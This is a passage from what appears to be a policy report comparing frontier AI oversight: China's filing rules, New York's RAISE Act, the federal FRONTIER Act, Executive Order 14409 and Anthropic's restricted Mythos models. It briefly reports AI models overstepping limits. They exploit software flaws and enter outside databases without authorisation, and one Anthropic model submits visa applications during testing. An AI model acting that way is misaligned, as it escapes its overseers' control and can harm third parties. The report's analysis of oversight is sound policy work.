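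It is less clear whether the filing requirement covers products sold only to businesses. Bit Wise reported anecdotes of regulators treating some of these products as public, but generally found the hurdles much lower than for consumer products. It suggested that some companies might concentrate on business customers for this reason, or launch overseas while waiting for clearance at home.

The filing system is built around services, and the Interim Measures do not mention publishing model weights. A developer that only posts an open-weight model online, without running a chatbot or API for the Chinese public, may therefore have nothing to file. If another company uses its own copy to offer the public a service, that company needs the full filing. Someone who downloads the weights and uses them privately does not have to file.

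The national standard partly deals with models that run on a user's own device. The provider must include software that checks the output against keywords and keeps safety logs, and must send updates when the device is online. This works for a phone assistant whose maker controls the software, but it would do little about a model that someone had downloaded and altered.

### Proposals for severe risks

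*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) describes Chinese AI policy as moving back and forth between control and growth, depending on how leaders saw the country's technology and economy. New rules have often followed new kinds of product. For example, measures on human-like interactive services took effect in July 2026, and the CAC accepted a filing for one such service that autumn.

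China may adopt a broader AI law. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China’s AI Governance* reports that national statute now includes a provision on AI, but without detailed duties. The legislature included an AI law in its work plans for 2025 and 2026, though no official draft had appeared. In July 2026, the National Development and Reform Commission, the main economic planning agency, said it would speed up the process.

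Scholars led by the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences have proposed a model law with a dedicated regulator and licences for high-risk AI activities. The law, which remains an academic proposal, would require permission based on an activity's risk, so it might cover work that never reaches the public.

The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November, discusses severe risk most directly. Researchers from Renmin University, the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance and the University of Cambridge led the work. It covers cyberattacks, biological misuse and loss of control, and defines frontier AI by capability, without a compute threshold.

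Where harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, the report recommends testing models for dangerous capabilities before deployment, against thresholds set in advance. The results could justify restricting a model's use or delaying its release. The report also urges caution in research and development that could lead to superintelligence until developers can show adequate safety and control, which would mean acting well before a company offers anything to the public.

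The report does not represent the position of any country, and it gives the CAC no new powers. But its contributors include Alibaba Cloud, Baidu and MiniMax, which also helped draft the national standard for filing. Some of the companies that helped write China's content tests are therefore already discussing tests for dangerous capabilities.

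## New York and the FRONTIER Act: registering developers

The United States has no federal register of AI developers, but New York is due to start a state register on 1 January 2027, and a bill in Congress, the FRONTIER Act, would create a national one. Both would register companies, whereas EU notices cover models and Chinese filings cover services. Companies on either American register would mainly report their identity, their owners and a contact for officials. The July 2026 version of the FRONTIER Act would also stop New York from enforcing its own register, so much of the debate over the bill has been about state law.

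### New York's RAISE Act

The Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act applies to companies that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. It places the heaviest duties on "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026.

A large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which also supervises banks and insurers. The statement identifies the company, its owners and the people the office can contact. Large developers pay fees toward the office's costs, and the state can fine a company that fails to file or files false information. The office cannot approve or block a model's release.

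The same companies must publish a safety framework and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Breaking these rules can cost up to $1 million the first time and up to $3 million after that.

### California's first year without a register

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, became law earlier, in September 2025, with the same two thresholds but no register. Each company works out for itself whether the law covers it, publishes a safety framework if it is large enough, and reports serious incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services, in most cases within 15 days. Illinois lawmakers passed a frontier safety bill, SB 315, shortly before the first federal draft appeared, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*.

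The Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, published a report on SB 53 in November 2026, *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026). The title describes the law's approach, in which companies design their own risk management and disclose the evidence for it, and public bodies get ways to check the companies' claims. Some of the risks that had worried lawmakers became real in the year after the law passed, when AI models found and exploited unknown software flaws and got into outside databases without authorisation.

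The report has less information on whether the law works, and it is too early to tell whether disclosure has made developers more careful. California is still deciding which companies the law should cover, how detailed their frameworks must be and how officials should sort through incident reports. Ziosi and colleagues also want more capacity to evaluate models, fuller reporting of serious incidents and a response to AI that automates its own research.

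A register might help a little to identify which developers are covered. It also depends on companies registering themselves, but if the list is public, rivals and journalists can notice when a company is missing.

### Who would register under the FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) with four co-sponsors on 23 July 2026. It came out of a broader draft, the Great American AI Act, which they had released in June. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no action on the bill since it was referred to two House committees on the day it was introduced. The bill will lapse if it has not passed by the time this Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

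The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, in which developers train a model further by rewarding good results. Many specialised models fall outside this definition. The filed bill misprints the threshold as "10✖26" (260), but the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* gives the intended figure.

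The bill sorts developers into three tiers, and each tier carries the duties of the ones below it.

| Tier | Test | Main duties the tier adds |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or started training, a frontier model | Publish a report with each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $50 million and AI development spending of at least $1 billion | Register; publish a safety framework; pay for a yearly audit; summarise risks from internal use every three months |
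| Very large frontier developer | Over 36 months, revenue above $5 billion and AI development spending of at least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verification organisation |

The financial tests cover the previous 36 months and apply again on the first day of each month. Spending includes the costs of training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, regardless of how the company accounts for them.

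A developer might have trained a frontier model and, over the past 36 months, had $60 million in revenue and spent $1.2 billion on AI development. It would meet both tests for a large developer but neither for a very large one. It would have to register, pay the fee, publish a framework and hire an auditor, but it would not need a licensed verification organisation. If the act had been law for over a year and the company first qualified on 1 March 2028, its statement would be due by 30 May, 90 days later. New York would not count this company as large, because its revenue averages $20 million a year.

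If the company's revenue were $45 million, it would drop out of the large tier, even with the same model and the same spending. A laboratory that had spent $5 billion but not yet sold anything would also fall outside that tier. It would still have to report serious incidents and publish a report when it released a frontier model. But it would not be on the register, and it might train for years before officials had any formal reason to know about it. A test that required either the revenue or the spending, instead of both, would close this gap.

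A new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would keep the register. This official could raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds by regulation but could not lower them. That limit makes sense if the main worry is that ordinary models will grow past 10²⁶ operations and harmless developers will have to register. It would be a mistake if better training methods let developers reach dangerous capabilities with less compute, because only Congress could then extend the rules to smaller models.

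### What registration would require

Starting a year after the act became law, a large developer could not "develop, deploy, or operate" a frontier model unless it had a current disclosure statement and had paid the fee. The statement would contain the company's names, its main address, its US offices and three points of contact.

A developer would also have to identify its owners. A private company would name everyone who holds at least 5% of it or has held that much in the previous five years. A publicly traded company would name only holders of 50% or more, so it might have nobody to name if its shares are widely held. This information could help officials trace a foreign investor or work out which parent company to hold responsible.

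The disclosure statement would not help officials judge a model, because it doesn't include the names of a company's models, let alone the training compute, security arrangements and test results that McKernon and colleagues wanted in their registry. Officials would get some of that information from the published reports that accompany new models, which must include the results of any catastrophic risk assessments. A developer could black out trade secrets and security details in the public version, but would have to send the Under Secretary a complete copy.

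Registered companies would renew their statements every year, or sooner if a frontier model changed owners or the information changed materially. The Under Secretary would publish a list of the companies, without their contact details, and set fees high enough to cover the cost of the register.

The bill bans developing a model without a statement, which resembles a licensing requirement, but it gives the Under Secretary no power to turn down a developer that has filed accurate information and paid.

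### The fine for not registering

A large developer that operated without a current statement, filed false information or failed to pay its fee would owe $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million over a year. The company in the example spends an average of $400 million a year on AI, so a year of fines would add about 0.9% to its costs. For a company that barely qualified as very large, they would add about 0.1%.

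Violating the other transparency rules could cost up to $1 million a day, or $365 million a year, 100 times as much. A company that badly wanted to keep its owners secret might choose to pay the smaller fine.

The bill may be tougher than this comparison suggests, though. The $1 million penalty applies to any violation of the transparency section, which includes the registration rules. A court would probably apply the more specific fine of $10,000 a day instead, but the government could argue for the larger penalty. The Attorney General could also ask a court for an injunction to enforce anything in the section, and an order to stop running an unregistered model would worry most developers far more than the daily fine.

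### Auditors and licensed verifiers

The FRONTIER Act relies on two kinds of private assessor. One is an auditor, which a large developer would hire every year to check whether it follows its own safety framework. The developer and auditor could not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment could not depend on the result. A developer could still do well in the audit by following a weak framework, but the Under Secretary would set minimum requirements that limit how weak a framework could be.

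For very large developers, an independent verification organisation (IVO) would also judge whether the safety measures are good enough. The developer would choose and hire an IVO licensed by the government. To get a licence, an organisation would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan explaining its methods, its staff's qualifications and how it would keep up with new technology.

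IVOs would assess whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk enough that a model's expected benefits outweigh it, given the likelihood and size of each. The bill defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model that helps with a weapon, carries out certain acts (such as a cyberattack) without meaningful human oversight, or evades control.

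This comparison is very hard because an IVO might have to weigh faster drug discovery against a small chance of helping someone start a pandemic, and nobody can estimate either with much confidence. The bill leaves the methods to the organisations and to later regulations, so two competent IVOs could disagree about the same model.

An IVO would report to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to explain how it will fix any problems, and the IVO would have another seven days to give its opinion of that plan. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the developer would have to send the Under Secretary its safety framework, a summary of the main findings and the IVO's opinion. If new information overturned an earlier finding, the IVO would have to send a further report within a week. If the IVO found an imminent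 catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce.

A bad report would not by itself stop a developer from releasing its models. Under the bill, only IVOs need a licence, and they do not have to finish assessing a model before its release, so a developer could launch a new model between reports.

IVOs would also have broad immunity from lawsuits over catastrophic harm caused by models they had assessed. The exception is deliberate misconduct that leads to death or serious injury, which a victim would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence. Few firms would enter this market if a single disaster could bankrupt them, so some protection is probably necessary. But the immunity removes one of the usual reasons for an assessor to be careful. The main remaining reason would be the risk of losing its licence, which the Under Secretary would have to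 revoke if models the IVO had approved turned out to be inadequately protected. An IVO could keep its licence if it had identified the problem and the developer had ignored its advice.

### Emergency orders

Another part of the bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a frontier model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. An order could apply to the whole model or only to particular users, purposes or means of access. Unlike the EU's market powers or China's filing rules, this power could clearly be used on a model that had never left its developer's computers.

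The Secretary would begin with a provisional order, based on a preliminary judgement. The developer would normally get a warning and a chance to fix the problem first, but the Secretary could skip this if the danger was too imminent to wait. The order would take effect as soon as the developer received it and last up to 45 days.

The developer would have ten days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have 30 days from the request to hold it and decide. The department would have to share the information it relied on and show that adequate evidence supports the order. If the developer requested a hearing a day after receiving the order, it would have a decision by day 31, and the provisional order would lapse within a week of the decision. If it waited until day ten, the decision could come as late as day 40, in which case the 45-day limit would apply.

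Before the provisional order lapsed, the Secretary could replace it with a 90-day final order, but would have to explain the facts and reasons in a written finding. The Secretary could renew a final order any number of times, but each renewal would need a new finding based on current facts. A model could therefore be off the market for up to 135 days before the first renewal.

A developer could challenge a provisional order in court only by claiming that the law or the Secretary's authority is unconstitutional. It could challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington, DC, which would have to set a timetable within ten days. The order would stay in force unless the court suspended it. The court could overturn the order if it was arbitrary or unlawful, but not merely because the court would have weighed the evidence differently.

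For up to 45 days, the department that shut down a model would also be the only body that could decide whether the shutdown was justified. Waiting that long could ruin a company with one product. The argument for allowing this is that a court battle could easily last longer than a cyberattack. The developer gets some protection, because every order must state the conditions for ending it, the Secretary must lift it once they are met, and Congress must receive a copy within three days.

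The penalties are much heavier than for the register. Violating an order could cost up to $10 million a day, and wilful violators could go to prison for up to ten years. An order would normally cover fine-tuned versions of the model and later models trained largely on its outputs. It would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly worked with it to get around the restriction, but not other people who had already downloaded an open-weight model.

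The bill would make these orders the only way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to complaints from Ball and ARI that officials held back models in 2026 without published criteria. Officials might still avoid the procedure by giving a different reason for restricting a model.

### Weak duties and missing auditors

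Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that a safety group thought the June draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. The July bill is open to the same criticism. Registration gives officials names and addresses, developers write their own frameworks, and a company can release a model even if an IVO still objects to it. Other proposals, including the MONITOR and SAFE AI bills, would go further.

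The sponsors see the light duties partly as a strength. In the Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte's *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), co-sponsor Scott Franklin argued that the bill would concentrate on a handful of companies and spare smaller ones unnecessary red tape. Another co-sponsor, Suhas Subramanyam, conceded that it was "not perfect" but called it a first step that could pass. Neither sponsor addresses the point about releases. The emergency orders partly address it, but they depend on someone noticing the danger in time, and the register would barely help with that.

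A second problem is that no IVOs exist yet. The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write the licensing rules, and very large developers wouldn't need an IVO until a year after the first one with room for a client was licensed. Even if that licence were granted the day the rules came out, the duty would begin about 18 months after the bill became law. If no organisation qualified, the duty would never begin. The sponsors evidently expected some difficulty, because the bill requires the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are and whether they can meet demand.

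The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan argued in its *Trahan Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026), written for the June draft, that private assessors are more agile than a federal regulator and can draw on the same kinds of innovation as the AI companies. The argument has some merit. The European Commission began enforcement with 36 people in its evaluation unit, so leaving the work to officials does not solve the shortage either. But agility is a reason to expect good IVOs eventually, and the more immediate question is what happens before they are ready.

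### Federal preemption of state laws

The wait matters more because the FRONTIER Act would preempt (override) state rules on the same subjects. The sponsors have changed this part of the bill more than once.

| Version | Effect on state law | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| June 2026 draft | Broad freeze on state AI laws | Three years |
| July 2026 bill | No state duties on developers concerning catastrophic-risk transparency, outside audits or incident reporting | No end date |
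| Trahan's summary of 19 November 2026 | More protective state laws could stand | |

Many people who wanted federal rules opposed the June version. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) warned that it could override all three state frontier laws. Bullock's *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) called it the best federal framework yet proposed but judged that it would do more harm than good unless Congress fixed the preemption. On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states signed a letter opposing the freeze, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). They expected technology companies to use the freeze to challenge state laws in court.

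After seven weeks of talks, the July bill limited preemption of state law to the subjects that the federal rules would cover. That change led Public Knowledge, a consumer group that had opposed the draft, to support the bill, according to the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)”*. States could still regulate child safety and how their own agencies buy and use AI, and they could still apply general laws that do not single out AI developers.

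The FRONTIER Act would still override New York's register. The July text bars states from requiring developers to register in connection with developing or releasing a model, if the requirement relates to catastrophic risk. Trahan's section-by-section summary lists RAISE, SB 53 and SB 315 as examples of the laws this clause targets. The wording is less clear than the intention, because it forbids states to adopt or enforce laws that impose "new" obligations, and California could argue that its duties are not new because they were already in force.

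ARI welcomed the changes but still objected to the timing. Preemption would begin immediately, while the IVOs that are supposed to replace state oversight would take years to set up. The duty to publish a report with each new model has no delay, but the federal register, safety frameworks and audits would start a year after enactment, and a state might be unable to enforce its own versions in the meantime. One supporter, quoted by Capitol Releases, wanted state laws to stay in force until the federal replacements were ready. That would be a simple change with little apparent downside for the sponsors.

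ARI also feared that the clause could reach beyond catastrophic risk to laws that protect patients and consumers. The bill preserves state consumer and privacy law, but it preserves rules on the use of AI only if they impose no duties on developers concerning how they build, test or release their models. A state that required the maker of a medical chatbot to test it for dangerous advice could end up in court over whether its law met that condition.

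The sponsors mainly argue that companies need one national standard instead of 50 different ones. They also point out that states would keep a role in enforcement. State attorneys general could choose to receive the confidential reports and sue for penalties, so the law could be enforced even if the federal government was reluctant to do so. But if the US Attorney General brought a case over the same violation, the state's case would have to wait. States also could not add to the duties Congress had chosen when a new danger appeared.

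A failed Utah bill is an example of the state laws that preemption could block, and it suggests that states may struggle to act even without preemption. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative, proposed requiring the largest developers to publish safety plans and report incidents within 15 days. The bill passed a House committee without opposition, but died in the state Senate after the White House wrote to the majority leader there that it was "categorically opposed". Broadband Breakfast notes that the FRONTIER Act's July text would bar the core of the Utah bill but leave room for its rules to protect minors.

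Under Trahan's November summary, the federal rules would set a minimum for states instead of a maximum. If Congress adopted this change, New York could probably keep the parts of RAISE that are stricter than federal law, and a state could require approval before release even though Congress had not. Companies would lose the single standard that the sponsors promised them in July. On the same day as Trahan's summary, three other House members released a plan, which the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) presents as much broader.

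It would also raise the question of what counts as "more protective". New York's list of large developers covers fewer companies than the federal one would, but the state's office might demand more from each. A second disclosure statement with much the same names and addresses would add paperwork without obviously making anyone safer, and developers could argue that a federal floor should not preserve that requirement.

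## The United States executive order: voluntary review before release

While the FRONTIER Act is pending in Congress, the US government already examines some frontier models before their public release. It does this under Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The order invites developers to share models that are unusually good at hacking and lets officials help decide who gets them first. Participation is voluntary, but critics say companies have little real choice.

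### What Section 3 provides

The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), begins with instructions for strengthening the government's own cyber defences. Section 3 deals with new models. It gave the Treasury, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, 60 days to set up a test and a framework for using it.

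The test is a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The agencies had to choose the score at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". This threshold is based on what a model can do, whereas those in the EU's AI Act and the FRONTIER Act are based on training compute. The drawback is that developers cannot run the classified test themselves, although they can estimate their own compute.

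The director of the NSA decides which models are covered, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the President's science adviser and the head of CISA. The agencies share their assessments with developers "as appropriate", so a company might not learn how its model scored. Christopher Koopman, who runs the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, objected in a post quoted by Breaking Defense (2026) that a developer can decline to hand over its model but cannot opt out of the label or contest it. His point applies mainly to models already on sale, because the NSA would struggle to test an unreleased model without its developer's help.

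Under the voluntary framework, a developer can ask whether a model it is still building would be covered. If so, it can give the government access for up to 30 days, on terms that protect its trade secrets and guard against leaks by insiders. This access comes before the developer releases the model to "other trusted partners", and the order sets no limit on how long those partners may have the model before the public does. A company that gave the government access on 1 September could open the model to partners on 1 October and to everyone else months later.

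The developer and the government choose the partners together. The aim is to let defenders find and fix weaknesses before attackers have an equally good tool. Elsewhere, the order mentions rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities as operators that could use covered models. But it has no criteria for choosing partners and no procedure for applying to become one.

Section 3 ends with a disclaimer that nothing in it authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing models. The disclaimer applies only to Section 3, so it is narrower than a ban on licensing, and Section 5 preserves every power agencies already have under other laws. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used one of those powers, export controls, to bar foreigners from Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models, and Anthropic took both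 offline.

### The staged release of GPT-5.6

The White House offices for cyber policy and for science and technology then asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release. A source said that officials stepped in because the model had "Mythos-like" capability. On 24 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick discussed the model with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Lutnick reportedly wanted to be sure that all the relevant parts of government had tested and approved it.

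The preview began on 26 June with around 20 companies. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reported that the government had approved their participation. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) said only that the company had shared the partners' participation with the government, which could mean that officials received a list and raised no objection. Nobody has published the list or explained how the companies got onto it.

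OpenAI's tests may help explain both why officials were concerned and why the company thought a wider launch was safe. The most powerful version, Sol, found bugs in the Chromium and Firefox browsers and some of the building blocks of an attack, but it did not assemble a complete working attack by itself under the test conditions. OpenAI accepted the limited preview as the best route to a broad release but did not want such a process to become "the long-term default", partly because it kept good tools from cyber defenders.

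The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a testing body in the Commerce Department, then ran further tests while OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 8 July, Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported that the government had given the company a "green light". A White House official disputed the phrase, saying "No such permission is required or granted". OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

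Altman said that OpenAI had made "many changes" during its talks with officials, including Lutnick and the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, but he did not describe the changes (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S*). He approved of government testing as long as the process was "understandable, fair and quick". The process was quick, but outsiders can't judge whether the delay made the model any safer without knowing what OpenAI changed.

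The release also took place before the order's framework existed. White House offices made the request, a Commerce Department centre ran the tests and cabinet members negotiated. The order, however, gives the decision on covered models to the director of the NSA. The episode is therefore better evidence of how the administration reacts to a model that worries it than of how the framework works.

### A framework that few people can read

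On 3 August the White House said that it had completed the framework by its deadline. Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026) reported that Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had commented on a draft. Officials went through the final version with companies the next day but did not publish it. The order classifies the benchmark but not the framework. An official said that this did not oblige the White House to "broadcast" the framework to everyone.

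What outsiders know comes mainly from people who attended the briefings. In their account, which appears in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework:

- covers closed models, whose developers keep the weights to themselves, if they have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks;
- leaves out open models;
- requires secure storage and detailed access logs during the review, and limits which employees can use the model;
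- gives the review to officials from several agencies instead of a single office.

The terms "state-of-the-art" and "national security risk" are not clearly defined. The wording might cover models that could help make biological weapons, which the order's cyber benchmark would not detect, or it might only restate the cyber test. Officials also encouraged companies to submit models that are nearly ready for release. Testers then see roughly what customers will get, but a developer that learns of a serious problem has little time to fix it without delaying the launch.

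Fortune (2026) reported that the companies at the meeting agreed to the arrangement, while smaller developers had to guess about the thresholds and the trusted partners. A start-up with a very capable model would not know whether to allow an extra month before its launch. The framework was still secret on 13 October, when Conner (2026) asked in *The Many Open Questions* which models it covered, who had seen it and whether it stopped companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

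### The SI Force and its deadlines

In the autumn the administration added a second arrangement, which relies on companies to check themselves. On 29 September, President Trump called for "tremendous self-regulation" after meeting technology executives. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of "consequences" for companies that fell short, but *Trump, Johnson preview a new AI self-policing pact* (Gold and Talcott, 2026) noted that enforcement was an open question. Six developers signed the resulting accord, the Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities. Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, describes it as a four-point plan based on internal controls and independent audits.

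A White House task force called the Super Intelligence Force, or SI Force, oversees this work. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. Its first action was to tell AI companies to report any rogue behaviour by their models and fix it immediately. It did this in response to an incident in which, according to a State Department spokesman, an Anthropic model had submitted visa applications during testing (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*).

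The SI Force adopted its charter on 15 October, starting a 120-day period to work out how the government should handle advanced AI. That period ends in mid-February 2027. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reported that the task force also commissioned a study from the President's science advisers on cybersecurity, biosecurity and control of models. The study could lead to reviews of biological risks as well as hacking, though the task force has not promised that.

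On 3 December the SI Force met the six signatories (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX) and set the first dates for the accord. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists them.

| Deadline | What each company has agreed to do |
|---|---|
| 31 December 2026 | Set up its own safety-monitoring team, engage an outside auditor and publish a timetable for technical safety controls |
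| 31 January 2027 | Bring minimum in-house standards for those controls into effect, and try to convene independent board members to check compliance |

The White House said the controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This responds to the incidents with AI agents earlier in the year.

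The pledges remain voluntary and set no deadline for the auditors' findings. A company could meet its commitment by signing a contract on 31 December, before the auditor had examined anything. The FRONTIER Act, by contrast, would require large developers to pay for an audit every year, and they could face fines. The accord has the advantage of starting now, and it may help create the auditing firms needed under the bill.

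CAISI, the government body that tested GPT-5.6, has become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In November, PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported that its staff had been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House had also asked OpenAI to hold back GPT-5.6. If the people who test a model answer to the people who negotiate its release, developers and the public have less reason to trust the results.

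### Is it a licence in practice?

Adam Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, published by the Center for American Progress two months before his October article in Lawfare, makes the fullest case for calling this licensing. Conner argues that the government's steps add up to a licensing regime, though no single step created one. The government set up a review and then forced Anthropic's models off the market. Two weeks later, OpenAI agreed to a limited launch and waited for officials to be satisfied. In Conner's view, the export controls now implicitly threaten every developer, which makes the programme voluntary in name only.

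The Center for American Progress is a left-leaning think tank, but the argument also has supporters on the right, such as Dean Ball. Ball added in Hyperdimensional in June that the administration did not seem to know what a company would have to do before officials were comfortable with a broad release.

Conner accepts that a government may need to act against a dangerous model and that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate, but he objects to how much discretion the government has. A president could secretly make one party's national committee a trusted partner before an election and leave out the other, or hold back one company's model while letting a competitor's through. Conner does not allege that either abuse has happened, but nothing in the published rules would prevent or reveal them.

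The order does not create a licensing system, because it does not make it unlawful to release a model without permission. Developers can legally skip the review, and the order gives officials no power to refuse a release.

They do have other ways to stop one. Export controls are an imprecise way to do this because they concern foreign access, but they also cut off American customers from two Anthropic models. A developer that has seen this may decide that a few weeks of review are better than the risk of suddenly losing its product. Outsiders can't tell how much that fear influenced OpenAI, which was already working with officials on the release before Anthropic withdrew its models.

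The arrangement also has no published standard and no appeal. Developers cannot read the benchmark, and Section 5 of the order states that the order creates no right that anyone can enforce against the government. A company that officials keep waiting would have trouble finding a decision to challenge, because the White House's position is that it never makes one. If anything, these gaps make the arrangement less like ordinary licensing, in which an applicant can usually find out what the regulator wants and contest a refusal.

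"Licensing" overstates what the law requires, but developers face more pressure than "voluntary" suggests. At least over models as capable as Mythos, the government has some of a licensing authority's leverage and few of its procedural limits. A clearer test would come if a developer declined the review and released such a model anyway. If the government allowed the release, Conner's case would look much weaker.

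Conner wants Congress to hold hearings and pass a law that lets the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to disclosure, court review and perhaps a congressional override. Bills such as the MONITOR Act would give pre-release review a statutory basis.

### The administration's case

The White House has consistently presented the order as cooperation rather than oversight. When Trump signed it, the White House said in a social media post that it was not conducting oversight of AI models, according to King & Spalding's *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). In July an official said that decisions about the timing and scope of releases "rest entirely with the companies". The order describes cooperation as a way to improve security without "overly burdensome regulation".

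There are decent arguments for this approach. A compulsory scheme would probably need a new law, and Congress moves slowly. The agencies had a voluntary framework two months after the order. Developers have reasons to cooperate, since a major cyberattack carried out with their model would be a disaster for them. The NSA also knows things about foreign hackers that a company's own testers do not.

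The secrecy is partly justified. If the benchmark were published, adversaries could learn what American agencies look for, and a developer could train its model to score just below the threshold. Those risks are a reason to hide the test questions, but a much weaker reason to keep companies from knowing how long a review takes, who conducts it or how to become a trusted partner.

The self-regulation that followed in the autumn also has supporters. *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, describes the accord as a positive step in many ways, but one that leaves other questions about governing frontier AI unanswered.

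### Gaps in coverage

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a July briefing for lawmakers, warned that a voluntary scheme could miss dangerous models if major developers declined to take part, if the criteria were too narrow, or if the review was too short to find the risks.

Participation depends largely on companies wanting to stay in the government's "good graces", as a source put it in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026). This is a strong incentive for American companies that sell to federal agencies, but a weak one for Moonshot and Alibaba, the Chinese developers of the advanced open models Kimi K3 and Qwen.

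The criteria turned out to be narrow in one important respect, because the framework leaves out open models. Reviewing these before release would arguably be more useful than reviewing closed ones. If testers miss something in a closed model, its developer can still add a safeguard or switch the model off, but the developer of an open model can't do this for copies people have already downloaded. The exclusion makes more sense as a way to protect open development than as a judgement about risk.

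Thirty days may be enough to run a prepared set of hacking tests, but it is less likely to be enough to discover abilities that nobody thought to test for. Because the review is timed to a planned release, a developer could also use a powerful model internally for months without triggering a review.

The Congressional Research Service was also concerned about resources. The order relies on existing budgets, and the Treasury had not specifically requested 2027 funding for a new clearinghouse meant to coordinate the search for software flaws. Collecting details of the most capable models, and of the flaws they find, in one place could also make federal computers a more attractive target for hackers.

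## Claude Mythos and Fable: access limited by the developer, then by export controls

Anthropic's Claude Mythos models are the clearest recent example of broad limits on access. From April 2026, the company chose which organisations could use them, because they were unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. In June, the US Commerce Department put export controls on Mythos 5 and its public version, Fable 5. Anthropic switched both off for every customer, and Fable became available again on 1 July.

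### Why Anthropic held back Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 and said it did not plan to make the model generally available. *Project Glasswing* (2026) described a general-purpose model whose hacking ability came from its skill at coding and reasoning. It could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people, mostly without human direction. Within weeks it had found thousands of serious flaws that the software's developers did not know about, including a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.

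Anthropic did not yet have safeguards that could reliably stop people from misusing such a model. It also expected other developers to reach the same level soon, so it gave defenders a head start through Project Glasswing. Eleven outside organisations joined at launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic also gave access to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

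On 2 June, Anthropic expanded the programme to about 200 partners (Tolomia, 2026, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*). The new partners came from more than 15 countries and included organisations in power, water and health care, according to Plushcap's *Expanding Project Glasswing*.

Partners could use the model for defensive work, such as searching their own code and open-source code for flaws or testing their own systems against attack. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in free usage. After that, partners would pay $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens. Partners agreed to share what they learned with one another as far as they could.

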